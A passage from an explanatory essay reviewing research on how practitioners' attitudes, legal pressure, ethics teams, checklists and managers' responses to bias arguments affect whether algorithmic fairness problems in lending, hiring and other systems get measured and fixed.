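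This is only one case, and the institute may have been unusually willing to change its mind. Many courts also kept using risk scores. Critics can therefore be loud and well informed and still not get a system removed, which is a risk for anyone who would leave a system unrepaired in the hope that complaints will end it.

Audits can lead to larger changes when the people behind them want that. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits by different kinds of organisation, lists abolition and the forced disclosure of secret contracts among the results of work by Foxglove, a legal group that acts for people harmed by technology. Academic audits occasionally led to reforms, but their effects were often unclear.

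### How strong the causal evidence is

Kaiser and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that signs of fairness can make people take discrimination less seriously. They assigned participants at random and found similar effects with several kinds of sign. The evidence that such signs help organisations win in court is suggestive, and there is almost no evidence that actually reducing an algorithm's disparity has kept the algorithm in use.

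Whether a fix is worth making depends partly on how much it weakens opposition. In the ten-year loan example, successful complaints lead the lender to replace its model with fairer loan officers after two years. If the fix reduced the complaints' chance of success by a third, refusing it would prevent more wrongful rejections than making it only if complaints against the unrepaired model had more than about a 94% chance of success. If the fix reduced that chance by two-thirds, the threshold would be 75%. A fix can therefore weaken opposition considerably and still be worth making, at least when complaints often fail and the fix does not spread the system to new users.

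Researchers could test the missing step with an experiment. They could show people the lender's original model, the repaired model with an announcement, the repaired model without one, and the original model with an empty promise of fairness, then offer them a chance to sign a real petition or donate to a campaign. If the empty promise reduced opposition as much as the actual repair did, the danger would lie mainly in what companies say about their fixes. The lender could then avoid most of that danger by lowering the threshold, publishing the number of qualified applicants it still rejects, and not calling its model fair.

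## Whether practitioners' attitudes change the systems they build

Someone at a company has to decide to look for a disparity, fix it and publish what remains. How much that person cares about fairness may matter a lot, or very little if data, deadlines and managers prevent them from acting on it. Interviews can't show which is true, and only two of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues were controlled experiments. The few relevant experiments suggest that an engineer's attitudes matter little when someone else has defined the task and chosen the data. Attitudes may matter more in earlier decisions, but the evidence for that is limited.

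### An experiment with 400 engineers

The largest experiment tested whether biased predictions come from biased programmers or biased data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied the algorithm to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in all.

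The data came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. It included everyone's score on a standard test, so the researchers could compare each prediction with the person's actual score. They also had the algorithms assess pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex, so any difference between the two predictions had to come from sex.

Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers at a well-known company. Another 60 were freelancers, with almost four years of work experience on average.

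The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

| Training data | Extra help | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None | The comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias and more hours of work |
| Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, but mostly not through less bias |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short technical guide | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

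In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?*, a public plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the unrepresentative data as a "dataset of convenience". The people in it fitted social stereotypes about who is good at maths, so an algorithm trained on it would tend to underrate women. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards within each group. Some students needed a more accurate algorithm than others to pass, and some earned more extra credit for the same improvement.

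### Data, reminders and advice

The training data explained most of the bias in the predictions, but about a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' effort. Engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more with good data, so engineers have more reason to put it in.

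How hard engineers work on fairness seems to depend on more than their commitment to it. These engineers received their data at random, so the groups should have cared about equally at the start, yet one group tried harder. An engineer who puts little work into a fairness problem may have decided that poor data makes the effort pointless.

The reminder made algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance. Bias is an algorithm's average error, and variance measures how widely its errors scatter around that average. Mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose an algorithm underrates women by 6 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. Its mean squared error for women is 6² + 8² = 100. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 5, the mean squared error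 drops to 6² + 5² = 61, but the algorithm still underrates women by 6 points on average. A manager who judged the reminder by accuracy alone would overestimate how much it had helped women.

The technical guide was a jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples. A standard method is to give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the sample. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

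The finding that engineers who understood the guide produced less biased algorithms is weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers could only randomize who received the guide, not who understood it. Those engineers were probably more skilled and might have produced less biased algorithms without it. Still, the result fits the earlier reports of practitioners running fairness metrics they don't understand, and an engineer who cared more but had the same skills might do no better.

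### Engineers' implicit biases

The engineers also took an implicit association test on gender and careers, which infers unconscious associations from how quickly people sort words into categories. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers with less biased scores wrote less biased algorithms, or that women or members of minorities did. Only about 5% of the engineers were black or Latino, some 20 people across four groups, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference for them.

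Averaging a man's and a woman's algorithms gave better predictions than averaging two men's. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging cancelled fewer of them. This is a reason to hire a more varied team even if none of its members cares about fairness.

The result for implicit bias is reassuring for anyone who worries that engineers unknowingly write their prejudices into code, but it is much weaker evidence about ambivalence. An engineer who is quick to associate men with careers may still work hard to treat women fairly. Others may show no bias against women but not care whether a model is fair, put a product launch before fairness, or think that fairness is another department's job.

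The assignment also made fairness unusually easy to pursue. The researchers graded all the engineers' predictions on a representative group, whatever data the engineers had received. Even an engineer indifferent to fairness therefore had a good reason to correct for the skewed sample, since doing so could be expected to improve the grade. At the lender, by contrast, closing the gap in wrongful rejections may reduce profit, and perhaps nobody will check whether the gap exists. Attitudes are most likely to matter when fairness requires giving something up, and this experiment did not create that situation.

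### Telling programmers that fairness is their job

One common form of ambivalence is doubting that fairness is part of one's job. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, tested whether a short text could change this attitude. They recruited 263 computer programmers in the United States for a five-minute online survey and randomly assigned each of them one of two narratives.

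According to the first narrative, the programmer's role was technical. Bias was a matter for specialised teams, governments, companies and "higher-ups", and human rights were a matter for lawyers and social scientists. Fully autonomous systems would eventually bear moral responsibility themselves. According to the second narrative, the role was both technical and ethical, programmers shared responsibility for fairness with all these groups, and a machine could not be responsible for anything. Both narratives attributed their opinions to a consensus among leading experts, so at least one of them was false.

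The programmers then rated their agreement with nine statements of intention, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." They also answered four questions about whether society should try to make groups more equal. The researchers divided them at the median into those who were more and less opposed to group equality. The average intention to correct bias, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

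| Programmers | Told that bias is not their responsibility | Told that they share responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| More opposed to group equality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less opposed to group equality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The narrative had a large effect on the half of the sample more opposed to equality (0.79 standard deviations) and almost none on the other half (0.05).

Román Almánzar and colleagues describe the first group as preferring a hierarchy between groups, but that is too strong for many of them. The median was 2.5 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint is 4, so someone who scored 3 leaned towards equality but still counted as favouring hierarchy. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about lukewarm supporters of equality than about committed opponents, which makes it more relevant to ambivalent practitioners.

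There was also no group that read a neutral text or nothing, so the second narrative may have raised people's intentions, or the first may have lowered them. If the first narrative lowered intentions, employers could avoid much of the damage just by not telling engineers that fairness belongs to the legal department. If the second raised them, employers would need to actively make the case for responsibility.

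More importantly, the experiment measured intentions, not code. The programmers answered minutes after reading what experts supposedly thought of people in their position, and some may have repeated what seemed to be the approved answer. They also only had to agree with a statement, not delay a launch, argue with a manager or accept a less profitable model. Interviews with practitioners contain many accounts of people who wanted to correct a bias and could not. The result shows that doubts about whose job fairness is can shift quickly, at least in what people say, but not that any applicant would be treated differently.

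### Helping engineers notice a problem

An engineer cannot act on a problem they haven't noticed, however much they care. In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) calls the relevant ability "ethical sensitivity" and divides it into three activities: recognising that a technical task has an ethical side, working out the particulars of the situation, and deciding what to do.

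Boyd gave engineers an ethically problematic task with unfamiliar face recognition data and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset and answers standard questions about it, such as how its creators collected the data and whether there are tasks it should not be used for. These engineers opened the datasheet, mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to understand the issues they had found.

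Some of this effect may be shallow. A datasheet includes direct questions about ethics, so an engineer who reads it while thinking aloud is likely to mention ethics. People may also look harder for problems when a researcher is listening. An engineer can also notice a problem, describe it accurately, and still train the model.

Holstein and colleagues interviewed product managers who did not at first recognise their own fairness problems. A datasheet might have helped them, but someone would have had to write it first. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* points out that there is little research on whether such documents suit the people who have to write and use them.

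### Choosing which features to build

A newer experiment looked at an earlier stage, when a team decides what a product should do. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 27 pairs of software engineering students a list of 24 proposed features for a fictional bank's AI system, which would assess credit risk and help approve loans. The researchers had classified each feature as fair, unfair or neutral, but did not tell the students. Each pair discussed the list for about an hour and gave every feature a priority from 1 to 4.

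In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQ, and in the other 14, both students were heterosexual. Both kinds of pair generally favoured the fair features, but the pairs with an LGBTQ student rejected the unfair features more consistently and made fewer mistakes about fairness. In their reasons, they wrote more about inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs wrote about the product's goals.

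This result and the experiment on 400 engineers are not enough to conclude that who is on a team affects what it chooses to build but not how it writes the code. Magalhães and colleagues compared only 27 pairs and used descriptive statistics. They formed the pairs at random but could not assign sexual orientation at random, so the two sets of students may have differed in other ways. They also asked about several traits, including gender, race and disability, and chose sexual orientation afterwards because it gave them two groups of similar size.

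The instructions also limit what the experiment can show about attitudes. The researchers told every pair to lower the priority of any feature that seemed discriminatory, so the students showed how well they could spot unfairness when asked to look for it. A product team at a real bank may never receive that instruction.

### Where attitudes are most likely to matter

These results are compatible if attitudes have less effect on how an engineer codes a given task than on who chooses the data, what the model should predict, and whether anyone looks for a disparity. If a manager at the lender asks an engineer to reduce the ten-point gap to four, and shows them how, 30 more qualified applicants will get loans whether the engineer is committed or indifferent. If nobody asks, a committed engineer may compare the error rates anyway and discover the gap, while an indifferent one will release the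 model without knowing about it.

In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the researchers had already made the decisions where that difference would show. They chose the target, supplied the data and tested every algorithm for bias. Their main finding, that data matter most, makes the choice of data more important, and in most companies a person makes that choice, so ethics is still relevant. Similarly, the health algorithm's worst flaw was the decision to predict costs instead of illness, which excellent code would not have fixed.

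Engineers often do not make these earlier decisions, as the analyst interviewed by McCormack and colleagues explained. The attitudes of the senior leaders who make them could matter more than those of anyone who writes code. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) found that ethical arguments can change whether managers use AI at all.

This account is still an inference from experiments that each cover one part of the process. None of them measured practitioners' commitment to fairness and then examined what they built. A direct test would ask engineers to rank fairness against speed and accuracy, preferably weeks before they built a model so that they did not connect the two tasks. The engineers would then choose their own data and prediction target, and be rewarded only for a fast and profitable model. Researchers would measure the disparities in each model without having told the engineers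 to do so. If the engineers committed to fairness built models no fairer than the others did, ambivalence would matter much less than critics of the industry suppose.

Even if committed engineers built fairer models, it would be hard to say why. They might also be more skilled, or they might have joined companies that give them the time and data to do the work well. Good working conditions can also lead to some of the effort that looks like commitment, as they did for the engineers who received the better data by chance.

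## What gets fairness work done when commitment is weak, and whether it lasts

If few practitioners put fairness first, companies that make fairness fixes must usually have another reason. Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that could persuade reluctant teams and leaders to support responsible AI work: it can take little effort, bring long-term benefits, meet customer demand, or satisfy legal requirements. People can accept any of these arguments without caring about a rejected loan applicant, but each argument affects which fixes the company makes.

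### Four reasons that do not depend on conviction

The first argument is that building fairness tests into a company's testing software removes an excuse for not running them. A team facing a deadline will often skip a fairness test if it has to choose a metric, write the code and interpret the result. It is more likely to see the result if the software already shows error rates by group next to the sales figures. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports how 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies described their jobs. Some had built fairness measures into such software, and one warned that it was easier to get a measure included than to get anyone to act on it.

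Fairness work therefore probably has to take little effort for many ambivalent teams to do it, but low effort doesn't give them a reason to fix anything. Making the work easy tends to produce plenty of measurement and the easiest repairs. Even tools that take little effort can fail. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) notes that practitioners may ignore or misuse tools that don't fit their workflows and their employers' incentives.

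The business case for responsible AI is that it protects a company's reputation, keeps customers' trust and prevents expensive legal trouble. But practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed said this argument was more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others acted only where ethics and business interests already aligned.

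In the 2016 study of lending rules, giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan regardless of race cost the lender 6.5 percentage points of its maximum profit. An executive who cares only about profit should approve that fix if its reputational and legal benefits are worth more than 6.5 points. If they are worth two points, the executive should approve only a smaller fix.

Customer demand works faster, because a team can point to a sale it might lose this year. But there is little evidence for it. The two studies that Deng and colleagues describe both concern explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a system produced a result. Customers have an obvious use for explanations but less reason to demand fairness, because the people treated unfairly are often not the customers. Hiring software, for example, is sold to employers, not to the applicants it wrongly rejects.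 An employer may still ask for a fair product for fear of being sued, but then the pressure comes from the law.

Practitioners describe legal risk as the most powerful argument for fairness work, and it can persuade companies before a law takes effect. Deng and colleagues found that companies expecting regulation wrote internal policies, created jobs and set aside money. The argument works best in companies that already have a strong legal department. But a vague law rewards paperwork. A regulator may accept a fairness review that changes nothing, just as American judges accepted harassment policies without asking whether they worked.

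### How ethics staff change products without authority

Somebody inside the company has to make these arguments, and that person rarely has the power to give orders. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations whose work involved responsible AI. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Most commonly, their employers acted only under pressure from journalists or regulators.

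Some of them therefore applied the pressure themselves. They asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem, and one sent screenshots of bad results to influential colleagues. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

By 2023, more of this work was a paid job. Of the 26 people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, 21 were full-time employees. But they didn't own the products they were supposed to improve. One applied scientist, brought in before a major launch, was told the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found.

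*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that product managers controlled the staff, the schedule and often the money for better data. Ethics staff therefore had to win them over one at a time, and learned to choose their words carefully. One interviewee very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and instead offered to help it make a better product.

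Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had three main ways to get a product changed. They could present a problem as a legal risk or a product flaw, or present the change as a response to a public crisis. The legal argument was the strongest. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives.

These arguments led to changes. Some companies had whole teams working on fairness in ad delivery. Others required an ethics review before releasing a product, alongside the usual privacy and security reviews. During elections and public scandals, ethics staff could change models with much less resistance than usual. One emergency measure for sensitive content led to a broader project on such content.

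Ethics advocates often won only part of what they wanted. In one case, an ethics team worried that people would misuse a generative AI product and asked for limits on sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused to restrict a feature it wanted to sell but accepted the stricter limits elsewhere.

### What they give up

Fairness problems that fit none of the three arguments mostly go unfixed. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would badly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Some teams that had worked on explaining AI systems to users or giving users more control moved to legal compliance.

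The argument from product quality favours problems that affect many users, a flaw that matters especially for fairness. Suppose a product wrongly blocks 10% of the 900,000 people in a majority group and 20% of the 100,000 people in a minority group. One repair would cut the majority's rate to 8%, which helps 18,000 people. Another would cut the minority's rate to 10%, which helps 10,000. A team that counts users will choose the first repair, and the gap between the groups will grow from 10 percentage points to 12. That repair helps people, so ethics staff who have promised a better product will find it hard to argue that the team should have chosen the other one.

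Deadlines also push companies towards quick patches. One interviewee estimated that product teams would choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten if no responsible AI staff were involved. Another described a list of blocked words that a company introduced before public demonstrations of its new products. The list broke other systems at the company and left the underlying model unchanged.

Ethics staff therefore have much more influence over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement rarely conflicts with a launch, while a fix may delay it or remove a feature. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed seemed content with this, and thought the product manager should weigh the trade-offs. That is a reasonable view of who should design a product, but it means the person who best understands a disparity often has no say in whether it is acceptable.

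### Who bears the risk

When a company has no settled procedure for raising a fairness problem, the employee who raises it takes the risk. Ali and colleagues found that companies judged people by launches and measures such as revenue or monthly users, so delaying a launch could damage a career. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to someday discover a serious problem just before a launch, and saw nothing to protect him if he reported it. Similarly, many volunteers in 2019 could not work out how to describe their fairness work in a performance review.

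Speaking up may be riskiest for the people fairness work is meant to help. A woman of colour told Ali and colleagues that people who had experienced discrimination felt more strongly that they had to speak up, and that she had met open hostility when she did. Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

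These accounts come mainly from ethics staff, who know their own frustrations better than a product manager's reasons, and only from people willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined, citing confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. But a small check suggests that the ethics staff were not exaggerating their isolation. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

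### Why engineers listen to lawyers

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers who built recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, products or posts a person sees. The engineers worked at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 said their company had a fairness team, and all spent 10% or less of their time on fairness.

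The engineers treated lawyers and fairness specialists very differently. If the legal team said no, the engineers knew the answer was final and understood why. Most could choose whether to follow the fairness team's advice. They also found that advice harder to use, because it could contain unfamiliar terms or refer to an outdated version of the system.

Timing explains part of the difference. Lawyers joined a project at the start, when engineers were asking for data. The fairness team usually arrived after the model was in use, when changes were harder and engineers were busy keeping the system online. Several engineers wanted the fairness team to come earlier and to write guidelines as clear as the lawyers'. This suggests that some apparent indifference to fairness is a reaction to late, vague advice, which a company could fix without changing anybody's values.

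However, clear instructions are not always good. Legal staff mostly told engineers which data they could not use, such as sensitive personal attributes. One engineer said the team would normally just comply if the fairness specialists asked it to remove a single feature, but would need a broader discussion if the request involved a lot of work. Deleting a sensitive feature is usually the weakest fix, so engineers may most readily follow the advice that helps people least.

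The study is small and covers only companies rich enough to have separate legal and fairness teams. It was published in 2025, but the interviews took place in 2022. Even so, its main finding fits what ethics staff said about how much influence a lawyer's word has.

### Checklists

Checklists are meant to make fairness advice as clear as a legal rule. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed one with practitioners because they thought people might misuse checklists that ignored practitioners' needs (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). At the time, few practitioners used fairness checklists in their daily work.

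A general checklist has to suit a chatbot as well as a loan model, so many of its items will be too vague for either. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looked at how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own products. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers in that study rewrote items and built them into tools they already used. This is encouraging, since rewriting a fairness question for a particular product takes some thought. But rewriting also lets an ambivalent team remove the awkward questions.

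Even a carelessly completed checklist can help if somebody reads it. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that a checklist would not necessarily change a product by itself but could alert expert reviewers, who could then question the team. If nobody reads it, a checklist may mainly reassure the person completing it, which is useful only if their decision was right. One of the recommender engineers said that checklists helped them think through a decision and made them more confident in it.

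### How arguments about bias affect managers

Managers decide whether a company uses an AI system, and public debate about bias may influence them. Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested this with an online survey of American adults with management experience. About 500 people took part in the main experiment.

Each manager read two short cases and imagined being the executive in charge. In one, a technology company was considering a hiring algorithm, and 71% of the people the algorithm recommended for technical jobs were men. In the other, a bank was considering a lending algorithm that charged black and Latino borrowers slightly more than white borrowers. The managers then rated how strongly they would recommend each algorithm.

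Before the second case, a random third of the managers read a *Fortune* essay arguing that AI cannot be fully free of bias. Another third read a *Harvard Business Review* essay arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace. The rest read neither. The researchers also randomly varied whether managers saw baseline figures for the existing process, which was more unequal than the algorithm in both cases.

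| What managers saw | Change in how strongly they recommended the algorithm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Essay saying that bias is inescapable | −0.28 |
| Essay comparing algorithms with people | +0.19 |
| Figures for the existing process | +0.65 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the first essay would move an average manager from the 50th percentile of enthusiasm to the 39th. The second essay would move the same manager to the 58th instead, and the baseline figures to the 74th. The second essay's result is the least certain because it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance. The first essay did not significantly change managers' answers when they had to choose yes or no. A second experiment, with about 500 other people, again found a large effect from showing the baseline (0.55).

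The researchers then asked managers to imagine a team spending six months trying to make the algorithm fairer. This raised their recommendations by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered their estimated chance of a lawsuit or scandal by 0.61. Their yes-or-no answers barely changed. Managers who had read that bias was inescapable remained less enthusiastic than those who had read nothing.

This part of the experiment gives some support to the critics of partial fixes. The managers became keener to use the system and less worried about the consequences after receiving only a promise of effort, with no repaired algorithm or new error rates. They may have been right to expect an improvement, but a company that promised six months of work and achieved little could get the same reaction.

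### What the experiment implies for each side

In these cases, the argument that bias is inescapable made managers less willing to replace a process that was more unequal than the algorithm, though critics who want companies to abandon AI have some reason to keep making it. Some of the analyses suggest that the argument also made managers less likely to look up the baseline, even though it was one click away. Cowgill and colleagues point out that fear of lawsuits may drive companies back to human decisions because those are harder to audit, even if they are no fairer. A critic who objects to a particular system would do better to show what should replace it.

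People who defend partial fixes should show managers baseline figures instead of just asserting that humans are biased. In the experiment, the figures had more than three times the effect of the essay. To get such figures, they must first measure the existing process and risk finding that it is fairer than the algorithm. The experiment didn't test that case, but managers would presumably have become less keen on the algorithm, which would be the right response.

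A second result is a warning that critics of AI, as well as its defenders, can benefit from looking scientific, even when the technical language adds no new content. Other managers read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. The expert was either a sociologist who used only words or a physicist who repeated the argument in mathematical notation. When the report was critical, the mathematics made managers less likely to adopt the algorithm, by 0.21 standard deviations. Cowgill and colleagues write that it raised adoption by 0.27 when the report was favourable, but in their results 0.27 is the difference between the two effects. The actual increase was about 0.06, which could easily be chance.

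These results come from a survey held on 8 January 2020. Participants did not have to run the company afterwards, argue with a colleague or answer for a bad decision, and the researchers did not check whether the effects lasted until the next day. Only about half of the people in the main experiment said they made decisions about AI at work. Each side had just one essay, so the results may depend on how well those two were written. The results are better evidence that managers respond to comparisons than they are of what any company will do.

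### Cuts to ethics teams

Fairness work that depends on a few people can end when they leave. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept other responsible AI staff. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after the interviews. At one company, a volunteer informally took over some of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off.

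Cuts also weaken the ethics teams that survive them. Product managers who had been willing to cooperate became less willing when money was short, and ethics staff asked for less because their employers saw the work as optional.

The cuts don't prove that the industry has given up on this work. Deng and colleagues found signs in research from 2024 and 2025 that companies were creating more dedicated responsible AI jobs, although the teams remained badly understaffed. A company can also close a central team and move its duties into product teams. This may bring the work closer to the decisions that matter or leave nobody responsible for it, and counting job titles won't show which has happened.

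Some gains should outlast the people who made them. If an ethics team has built error rates by group into the company's testing software, the software will keep reporting them after the team has gone. A lowered threshold in a loan model is less likely to last. When the lender retrains the model on new data, the old threshold may no longer narrow the gap between groups, so someone has to check whether it still does.

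### Weaker legal pressure in the United States

The strongest of the four arguments has also weakened in the United States. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. Most algorithms that discriminate do so without anyone intending it, so the doctrine gave companies a reason to look for disparities. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders, proposed that the main federal law against credit discrimination should no longer cover disparate impact. In December the Justice Department withdrew rules that had applied the doctrine to organisations receiving federal money.

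Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into employment law in 1991, so a rejected job applicant can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. But an engineer who narrowed a lender's gap because a federal regulator was asking questions now has less reason to expect those questions. Other legal pressure expires. Court oversight of Meta's settlement on housing ads was due to end in June 2026, after which the settlement would no longer oblige Meta to keep correcting who sees the ads.

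Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed ethics staff between February and July 2023, when many companies expected stricter rules on AI. Staff who found the law their best argument then may therefore find it less persuasive now, at least in companies that operate only in the United States.

### Delayed laws in Colorado and Europe

Two laws seemed likely to replace some of that pressure. Colorado's AI law of 2024 would require companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, even when it is unintentional. State legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order.

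The European Union's AI Act classes hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Developers of these systems must, among other duties, check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Lawmakers were still revising the Act at the end of 2025, so its text and start dates may have changed since then.

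Delays like these can weaken a law before it takes effect. A company that hired fairness specialists in 2024 to prepare for a deadline has gained little over a rival that waited, so other companies may ignore the next deadline until it is close. The extra time could also help if companies use it to develop tests that work, but ambivalent companies have the least reason to do so.

A law's wording matters as well as its date. As passed in 2024, Colorado's law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed certain steps, such as assessing a system's likely effects, though the state could try to prove otherwise. Such a rule gives even an indifferent company a good reason to do the assessment, but much less reason to act on what it finds. New York City's hiring-audit law has a similar weakness, since it requires an audit but sets no limit on the gap between groups that the audit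 measures.

### When a policy adopted for show becomes real

Ali and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In the first, people ignore the organisation's stated policy. For example, a lender promises to test every model for fairness, but nobody runs the tests. In the second, people follow the policy but it makes no difference. The lender might test every model and file every report, while qualified applicants in one group are still ten percentage points more likely to be turned away than those in another.

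Companies seem to be getting better at avoiding the first kind. Deng and colleagues found that early studies often described principles with no connection to engineers' daily work, whereas recent ones describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and committees that oversee risky products. There is much less evidence of progress on the second kind, because almost none of these studies measured what happened to the people affected by the products. The second kind is also harder for outsiders to detect, since the company can produce all the right documents.

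Policies that start out weak sometimes gain force. Some of the product reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues describe were voluntary at first, and ethics staff had to chase teams to take part. These reviews later became compulsory, with support from senior leaders. By then the ethics staff had learned how to run them and the product teams had got used to them. Some executives read the review documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only flattering results.

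This can happen partly because a company cannot fully control the people it hires to improve its image. An executive may want an ethics team mainly for show, but the people who apply often believe in the work. They can cite the company's published principles to their managers, who may then be held to them, like the hypocrites Elster describes. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had tried to turn a public promise into a change in a product, though few had the authority to insist on it.

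In the successful examples, someone with power over a launch also eventually backed the policy. A review that product teams may ignore depends on the persistence of the staff who run it, and will likely end when they leave. The lender can remove that dependence by requiring an executive to sign off on the number of qualified applicants a model turns away in each group before it can launch. The executive may still accept a bad number, but has to see it and put their name to it.
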